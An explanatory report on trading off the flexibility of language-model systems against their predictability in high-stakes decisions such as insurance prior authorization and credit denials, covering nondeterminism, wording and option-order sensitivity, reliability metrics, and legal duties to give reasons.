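# Generative flexibility versus predictability in AI systems for high-stakes decisions

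## High-stakes decisions and the choice between flexible and constrained systems

Insurers, banks, tax offices and benefits agencies decide large numbers of cases under written rules. Because the rules are general, someone has to read each file, work out which rule applies and give reasons. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do a version of this work. A model can take a case described in ordinary prose and return a decision with reasons, even if its builders never foresaw such a case. However, its decision on any new case is hard to predict.

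Generative flexibility is the range of inputs a system can handle and outputs it can produce without being built specifically for each one. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do on a new case, including when and how it will fail. To make a system more predictable, designers can keep a model that writes its own decisions and improve it with better instructions, reference documents or further training. Alternatively, they can build the system so that certain decisions never pass through the model. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues for structure, calling reliability "first and foremost, an architectural property". That argument rests mainly on engineering practice, and evidence is needed to establish whether it holds for decisions about people's money and health.

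### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the response.

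The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each token depends on the ones before it, so if a decision letter opens with a refusal, the network computes every later token, including the reasons, as a continuation of that refusal. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, but they still generate each token from the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

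This loop isn't specific to insurance or tax. Jurafsky and Martin recount that until about 2019, builders usually labelled examples of one task and trained a classifier for that task alone. Modern models are instead trained on many thousands of instructions paired with responses. This process, called instruction tuning, seems to teach them to follow instructions in general, not just the ones in the training set. A model can also pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to the network. So a request that combines three rare conditions in a style nobody anticipated still gets a fluent and usually relevant answer.

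The same mechanism limits what instructions can achieve. The network assigns every token some probability at every step, however small. Telling it never to cite a rule outside the policy therefore makes such a citation less likely but not impossible.

### Decisions that need reasons

A justified decision is one that must come with reasons which the affected person, a reviewer or a court can check. The reasons have to do more than describe a process. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) separate explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person who receives it. "The model weighted your treatment history heavily" is an explanation. "The policy requires six weeks of treatment and your file shows four" is a justification, and a patient with a fifth and sixth week of receipts can answer it. *Record Sufficiency*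 (2026) adds a practical condition: nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision-maker never recorded. (What the law requires varies by field and country.)

A decision is high-stakes when errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse or are found late. Prior authorization in US health insurance is an example with all three features. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes how an insurer reviews whether some tests and treatments are medically necessary, and so whether it will pay, before they are provided. Automated rules increasingly screen these requests or carry out the review. A wrong refusal can delay the discovery of a tumour or an infection, and a successful appeal does not give back the lost weeks. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) made steps similarly irreversible in a simulation of this work, where an agent cannot edit or rerun a step after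 submitting it or passing it on.

A silent error is a wrong decision that takes effect without any sign that it needs review, so it may be discovered late. For example, if a patient accepts an insurer's mistaken refusal to cover a scan and goes without it, the insurer's records show only a closed case.

### One scan request, five designs

BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *MRI Lumbar Spine* sets out the insurer's criteria for magnetic resonance imaging of the lower back. For ordinary back pain, the main way to qualify is to have tried at least six weeks of non-surgical treatment within the last six months without success. That treatment must combine an active component, such as physical therapy, with an inactive one, such as medication. Home exercise counts as active only if the file includes a plan from a physician, physical therapist or chiropractor and follow-up notes on whether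 the patient completed it. Patients with certain new neurological signs, such as foot drop, can qualify without the six-week wait.

A hypothetical patient has had eight weeks of back pain with no neurological signs. The office note reports daily ibuprofen and "home exercises" for the whole period, without improvement, and follow-up visits that confirm both, but it includes no exercise plan. The file does not meet the criterion, though adding the missing plan could change that. The request could pass through five kinds of system.

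1. A model that simply answers takes the note and writes a decision letter. It might approve because eight weeks is more than six, or refuse and cite a requirement from some other insurer's policy.
2. A model with retrieval gets help first. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, means finding relevant documents and putting them in the model's input before it answers. The passage on home exercise is now in front of the model, which may or may not apply it correctly.
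3. A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of the task, here the insurer's past requests and their outcomes. It will tend to treat the note as past reviewers did, so if they routinely overlooked missing exercise plans, it probably will too.
4. A model limited to fixed answers can return only "approve", "refuse", "request documents" or "send to a nurse". Software compares the probabilities of these four labels and takes the highest, much as Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A template supplies the letter.
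5. A model that only extracts facts fills in a form: eight weeks of symptoms, medication yes, home exercise yes, exercise plan no, neurological signs no. A rule engine then takes over. This is conventional software that applies written rules to stated facts and returns the result they imply (a symbolic solver is one kind). It returns "criterion not met: no exercise plan on file".

The "send to a nurse" label is an example of abstention, in which the system leaves a case for a person to decide. The share of cases the system decides itself is called its coverage, which is unrelated to insurance coverage. Any of the five designs could include abstention, but abstaining would lower coverage.

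*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example of a coded rule, which returns "covered" when a service is telemedicine, takes place in real time, uses audio and video, is based at home, and is outside a facility. The engine only assists human reviewers, who make the final decision.

Parts of the scan policy would translate into that form easily, such as "six weeks within six months", which only requires arithmetic. Deciding whether there is a "lack of meaningful improvement", one of the policy's definitions of failed treatment, requires judgement. Where the policy does not address a patient's condition, BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina falls back on widely accepted standards of care, which no list of coded conditions captures in advance. A single document can therefore contain some material that suits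 a rule engine and some that seems to need a flexible reader.

Written criteria also change. Evolent (2026) publishes a guideline for the same scan in nearly the same words, and its marked-up revision for 2026 changes one of the signs that support approval from "increased" to "decreased" muscle tone in the legs. Updating a rule engine would mean editing one line, but a model fine-tuned on older decisions may keep reproducing the old criterion until someone retrains it.

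### Telling a constraint from a fix

An architectural constraint is a limit enforced by the system's structure, such as a fixed list of answers or a separate rule engine, which the model cannot override by what it writes. An incremental fix, such as better prompts, retrieval or fine-tuning, improves a free-writing model but leaves the decision to it. Product descriptions often use "guardrail" for both, but the model's own text can cause the forbidden outcome only if the guardrail is an incremental fix.

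Applying the test requires naming the outcome first. The table covers three outcomes that an insurer might want to forbid. Its entries are based on the assumption that the templates and the coded rules match the policy.

| Design | Can the model's text cite an invented criterion? | Can it misapply a criterion to correct facts? | Can it misstate the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
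| With retrieval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed answers, template letter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fact extraction and rule engine | No | No | Yes |

In the fixed-answer design, the model doesn't write an account of the facts, but it can still choose a label based on a misreading. The last column is "yes" in every row, which is the main reason not to treat "constrained" as a synonym for "safe". If the model enters "exercise plan: yes" by mistake, the rule engine will apply its rules correctly and approve the request.

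Small differences in construction can determine whether a system is flexible or constrained. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that lists two permitted choices, (P) and (N), and ends with an open parenthesis, which makes one of them very likely to follow. This is an incremental fix, because the model can still write something else. Software that compares only the probabilities of the two choices is a constraint, because it ignores every other token.

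In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) compared a policy written into the prompt with a policy enforced in code. A small model had to find a person in an invented directory of 200 people from a partial description, choosing at each turn whether to ask for a missing detail, check a candidate or backtrack. In the hardest of the five scenarios, it succeeded 35% of the time with or without the policy in its prompt. When the model only estimated how sufficient and how correct its information was, and code chose the action, success rose to 100%. In the other four scenarios, the prompt with the policy reached 95% or more. The task is artificial and the model tiny, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The code version also separated the estimates from the single model call, which may explain part of the gain.

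A second model that checks the first is harder to classify. Nowaczyk counts such verifiers and critics among the parts that make a system reliable. Suppose one model drafts the letter, another compares it with the policy, and software sends the letter only if the checker returns "pass". An invented criterion reaches the patient only if the drafting model writes it and the checking model passes it. If these failures had rates of 5% and 10% and were independent, both would occur in 0.5% of cases. They probably are not independent, since two models with similar training may misread the same ambiguous note. Either way, some combination of model outputs would still send the forbidden letter, so by the test the checker is an incremental fix, though possibly a very good one.

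The software around the checker can still impose a constraint. It can send approvals automatically but route every proposed refusal to a nurse, whatever the checker returns. Neither model can then refuse a patient without a person's involvement, even though the models and their error rates are unchanged.

### What predictability is not

People often use "predictable" to mean deterministic, accurate or explainable. Systems can have any of these properties without the others.

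A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Always choosing the most probable token makes a language model more deterministic, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct or that it stays the same when the input is reworded. A model that refuses a request every time the note reads "home exercises" might approve it every time the note reads "exercises at home as instructed". Rule engines can also be consistently wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for imaging when a patient's 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. One patient's risk is 5.57% when calculated over all of a model's possible diagnoses, so the rule approves the imaging. But the request form may list only two coded diagnoses, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, which together account for 70% of the probability. A rule that receives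 only those codes can refuse the same patient every time.

A system can behave consistently and still be wrong. The best-scoring agent that Chen and colleagues tested, built on Anthropic's early-2026 model Claude Opus 4.6, attempted 25 insurer-side review tasks three times each. It passed 10 tasks on all three attempts, failed 14 on all three and had mixed results on one. It was far less consistent on 25 care-management tasks, passing one every time and 11 on some attempts but not others.

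Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, and it leaves out where the errors fall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific, known tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering the view that expected failures are preferable even to rarer, unexpected ones. (Their own measure of predictability is narrower than the definition used here: it tracks whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.)

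A hypothetical example shows why an insurer might agree. System A gets 950 of 1,000 scan requests right, and its 50 errors are scattered among them. System B gets 900 right, but all 100 errors fall among the 150 requests that rely on home exercise. Once staff know this, they can handle those 150 and leave the other 850 to system B, which decides them without error at 85% coverage. To catch system A's 50 errors, staff would have to reread all 1,000 files, and any error they missed would be likely to go unnoticed.

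Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reached its output. A rule engine with a threshold mistyped as eight weeks instead of six is fully explainable, but it makes the wrong decision for every patient between the two thresholds. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that justifiability, an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct, serves people better than transparency. A printout of the mistyped rule would show a patient how the system reached its refusal, but the patient would still need the written policy to see that the refusal was a mistake. A system can also be accurate without being explainable. A classifier that returns only "approve" or "refuse" might be right 99 times in 100, but the patient it gets wrong would have no stated reason to dispute.

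## Why a generative model's decisions vary, and how this is measured

Two patients with the same medical facts can get different decisions from the same insurer's model. The software may have picked tokens at random, or the server may have rounded numbers differently because it was busy. The patients' doctors may have worded their notes differently, or the provider may have updated the model between the two requests. Engineers can eliminate the randomness and the rounding differences, but wording still affects the decisions of a deterministic model.

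### Variation that engineers can remove

Random sampling is the most familiar cause of variation. Suppose a model writes its decision as a single word and gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. If software samples in proportion to those probabilities, the same request gets an approval about three times in ten. Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation because the software then always takes the most probable token. Software can also keep sampling but reuse the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so that every rerun makes the same draws. But Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

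Even at temperature zero, hosted models can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, 2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and their software divides up the model's sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at a busy moment than at a quiet one.

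The differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token is enough to change the rest of the text. Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

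He's remedy fixes the order of additions for each request, whatever else is in the batch. For example, when the software sums over 1,000 earlier tokens, it always splits them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method chooses the number of blocks based on the load. With this change, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also slowed the software. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

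vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, both adopted the approach. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in a server's output when a single request in the batch needed determinism, and suggested that this was why operators mostly kept the technique for debugging and verification. The cost has since dropped. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the two programs' deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The guarantee covers only one configuration of hardware and software, though. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that results can change again when an operator splits the model across a different number of processors.

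Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Answers to harder questions may change more often, since near ties should be more common there. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave models the facts and both sides' arguments in 500 disputes from real cases and asked which party should win. Even at temperature zero, leading models of the time sometimes chose different parties when asked the identical question again. An insurer that runs its own model can now prevent this with little overhead, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to do it.

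### Variation that remains in a deterministic model

Determinism guarantees one output for one input. But two doctors rarely write the same note about the same facts, so their patients' inputs differ.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured how much wording can change a model's advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about consequential choices in healthcare, money, careers and legal claims. Each scenario stated the same odds in two ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models, all run at temperature zero, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4% of pairs, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. In a follow-up with three of the models, the two wordings produced substantially more disagreement than reruns of the same wording did, so the numerical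 differences that remain at temperature zero can't explain the result.

Answers reversed directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of pairs. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. In an insurer's system, "uncertain" would probably send the case to a nurse. A nurse might then review one patient's case while the system automatically refuses another's because their doctors phrased the same odds differently. In the follow-up, putting all probabilities into a standard form reduced changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

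Other kinds of rewording can also change a model's decisions. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), 11 models changed their decisions on 22.6% of paired finance cases when a cue about someone's authority varied, and on 20.4% when the framing varied. The study compared only one run of each version, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with its own reruns. It tested 25 models that judge other systems' output. Rewording the request reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

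Good evidence also points the other way, from decisions closer to an insurer's. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added emotional appeals to cases that eight models had to decide under stated rules in healthcare, finance and education. The effect was negligible. Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions, was 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points around a 50% approval rate. Comparable studies of people found effects about a hundred times larger. These results may differ from Zhang's because a sad story is irrelevant to a six-week rule and easy to set aside, while a probability is what the decision depends on. If so, wording should matter least where a rule settles the case and most where the policy calls for judgement, as with "lack of meaningful improvement" in the scan policy.

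A model asked to pick from a list may also choose differently when the options are reordered. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises the research. An early study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% between different orderings of the same options. They suspected that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. A July 2026 study by Tamba tested every ordering on four commercial models and could detect a bias towards certain positions only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%, which fits that explanation.

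The problem nearly disappears on easy questions. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options on three simple classification sets and found that between 0% and 2.4% of gemma4-31b's answers changed. The model was at least 96.6% accurate on these sets. Strong models can still show a small bias in large samples. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five options at random and collected 29,580 answers from Claude on questions about military escalation. A model unaffected by position would choose each option 20% of the time, but Claude chose the first 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that the bias was smaller in frontier models than in weaker ones but still present.

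*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) bears most directly on abstention. The researchers kept the model and its settings fixed and changed only the order of the options, one of which was "unknown". On 7.8% of items, the model switched between answering and abstaining. These switches nearly cancelled out, so the overall abstention rate under a single fixed order differed from the position-neutral rate by only 0.21 percentage points. An insurer that tracked only how many cases the model answered would not notice that the order of the options affected which patients saw a nurse.

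Software can stop this variation by always listing the options in the same order, but the model will still slightly favour whichever label comes first in every case. Designers can also average the model's choices over several orders or, as *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes, use models built to ignore option order.

### Changes of model version

An insurer that tests a model in March may be using a different one by June, because providers retire and replace models and sometimes seem to change one without renaming it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect over eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026. The effect was absent from all eight runs of the same protocol in June. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but they had no direct evidence,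 and this is a single case. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of Claude models, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, while Sonnet 4.5 was stable over the same two days.

Updates usually raise average accuracy, but a higher average can hide cases that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign that would identify those cases in advance and found none that worked across models. The alternative is to retest. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested and may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool.

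Keeping a private copy of an open model removes this source of variation. However, the copy doesn't receive later improvements, and its answers can become wrong when the tax rules it learned change.

### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al.) defines twelve metrics based on these concerns, grouped under four headings. It tests agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps.

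| Heading | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Tool faults; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence tracks its success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
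| Safety | How often the agent breaks constraints, and how badly | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations |

In the table, "predictability" has the researchers' narrower meaning. The consistency and robustness metrics are also relevant to how well people can predict what an agent will do.

Outcome consistency is the simplest to work through. The researchers run each of $T$ tasks several times. If $p_1$ is the share of successful runs on the first task, $p_2$ the share on the second and so on, the score is the average

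$$\frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. Two runs of the 90% task agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, but the score is lower because the formula rescales agreement so that a coin flip scores 0.

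A task that always fails also scores 1, because (0 − 1)² is 1. The metric is designed this way to keep it separate from accuracy. An agent that passes the same 60 of 100 tasks every time scores 1, while one that passes each task 60% of the time scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate. The drawback is that an inaccurate agent can score well. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 71.1% accurate but has a lower consistency of 0.71.

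The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, a combined measure of how well confidence matches results. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to test agents in that industry that draws on the same measures but keeps them separate, with minimum results set before testing starts.

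### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20% and changed data formats. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

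Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. But the two scales aren't really comparable. Robustness, which is part of the reliability score, is a ratio to the agent's own normal accuracy, so even a weak agent gets nearly full marks if it is equally weak in all conditions. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. Between the lowest and highest scores, that shortfall shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

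The individual scores vary more. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the instructions hurt some agents' performance more, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Bigger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The results on confidence matter most for abstention, because a system that hands over its doubtful cases must be able to identify them. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and average success, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the chance that an agent reports higher confidence on a task it passed than on one it failed, has not improved as much. Guessing would score 0.5, while the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. Such an agent could correctly estimate that it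 gets four in five cases right, yet be barely better than chance at identifying the ones it gets wrong. The researchers measured confidence by asking the agent afterwards. Other methods might work better, but the researchers note that typical users of frontier models can only use this one.

Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading an instruction does less damage on τ-bench because that benchmark allows only a narrow set of valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start an entirely different search. If they are right, designers can make a system more consistent by restricting what the model can do, without changing the model. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, so the comparison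 does not isolate the effect of restricting actions.

Perhaps none of this will matter once models are accurate enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, take up this objection. They reply that autonomous work in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable errors became tolerable, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. Those thresholds are the researchers' judgement and not a measured result. (The post also gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. That range is out of date, because the original formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.)

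### Models from the second half of 2026

The gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed on well-specified tasks but remains wide on difficult, open-ended ones. In late November 2026, the Princeton tracker listed no models from the second half of the year, so the evidence for this comes from other tests, most of which measure only consistency.

The most encouraging results come from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks involving long chains of requests to other software. Every model completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. For frontier models, that share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while for the small model GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. Inconsistency has therefore become a minor problem for the best models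 on this kind of work. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a narrower task, extracting facts from technical datasheets, which resembles filling in a form for a rule engine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repeat.

Models are less consistent on harder tasks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program inside a game engine and Claude Fable 5 came first, success was about 31 points lower when all five runs had to succeed than when only one did. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, but on all five runs for only 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks and on all five runs for 9. These results favour Claude Opus 5.5 when someone can check several attempts and pick the best, but a patient gets only one decision, which favours the more consistent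 GPT-6 Astra.

Averages hide most of this variation. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score was the most stable of any model from run to run, at ±0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model, got a different score. The increases and decreases almost completely cancelled out in the total. An insurer could therefore see the same approval rate every month while a particular patient's approval depended on the run.

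Repeating a task under identical conditions also misses failures that appear only when conditions change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. All 13 models that attempted each task four times had more tasks that they failed on every attempt than tasks that they failed on only some. The outcome-consistency formula gives a perfect score to a task that a model fails every time.

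## What a duty to give reasons demands of a system

A system that refuses the same patient on every run is consistent, but the patient still needs to know why it refused and what would change the decision. Any current language model can write a letter that appears to explain both, but it is much harder to establish that the reasons in the letter produced the refusal.

### What a justification has to do

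A justification has to state the facts and rules behind a decision, match the process that produced the decision, and give the affected person something to contest. A text can do one of these without the others. For example, a free-writing model refuses the scan for the back-pain patient, whose file mentions home exercise but contains no exercise plan. When a reviewer asks why, the model generates the explanation that the policy counts home exercise only with a plan, and that the file has none.

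This is excellent as a statement of facts and rules. It matches the file and the policy, and the reviewer can check it against both.

We don't know whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. The model wrote it after the refusal and would probably have given a plausible reason whatever the cause. The real cause might have been the doctor's wording or the order of the options in the prompt. To test the explanation, the reviewer can add an exercise plan to the file, change nothing else and run the model again. If it still refuses, the missing plan was not the whole reason.

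A mismatch also makes the decision harder for the patient to contest. Suppose the patient obtains the plan, resubmits the request and gets a second refusal because the follow-up notes are too vague. Each letter gives a reason that can be checked, but addressing the first reason could never have got the patient a scan.

Perhaps it shouldn't matter whether the stated reason matches the actual cause. The policy does require a plan, so the refusal was correct whatever caused it. People also write up their reasons after deciding, and they are often wrong about them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason.

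This objection works where a rule settles the case and someone has checked both the rule and the facts. It is much weaker where the policy calls for judgement. A model could give "the patient has already improved meaningfully" as a reason in almost any borderline case, and only the real cause of its decision would show whether it treats similar patients alike. Models do have one advantage over human reviewers here, because they can be rerun with a single fact changed.

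### Credit denials in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Act's text on govinfo, a statement of reasons is sufficient only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing "internal standards" or a failing credit score isn't enough.

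The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An older case published on Justia shows what this rules out. General Motors Acceptance Corporation told an applicant named Fischl that his "credit references are insufficient". Fischl argued that the actual grounds were his short credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing debts. The appeals court agreed that the stated reason was inadequate.

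In another respect, the duty requires less than a full justification. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason even though "too short a period of residence" would be more useful.

The rule also leaves lenders some choice in how they identify the principal reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. In this hypothetical example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scores 80.

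| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Income | 50 | 41 | None | 45 | None |

The first method lists payment history first, and the second lists length of residence first. Both answers are acceptable because both come from points the system assigned. A language model that reads a whole application and writes "refuse" assigns no points to factors, so the lender would have to work out which factors the model used. The experiments below show that asking the model is a poor way to do this.

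Recent changes have left this duty in place. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that complex algorithms did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules, policy statements* (2025) also lists as withdrawn a 2023 circular on how lenders use the sample forms for these notices. But the circulars only interpreted the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. They don't remove the duty. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports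 that two organisations challenged the amendments in court on 29 October.

Colorado will soon require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account and give them a way to correct errors. This helps applicants whose data are wrong, but not those whose applications the model misjudged from correct data.

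Different rules cover the scan request. When a US employer's health plan refuses a claim, the Department of Labor's claims regulation requires the plan to give specific reasons and cite the plan provisions behind them. The plan must also describe any missing material that would complete the claim and explain why it needs that material. The back-pain patient's refusal letter should therefore ask for the exercise plan.

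### Automated decisions in the European Union

The main European ruling began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision had to determine what the company should disclose, and referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

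In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), C-203/22, the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides in private how much the customer may see.

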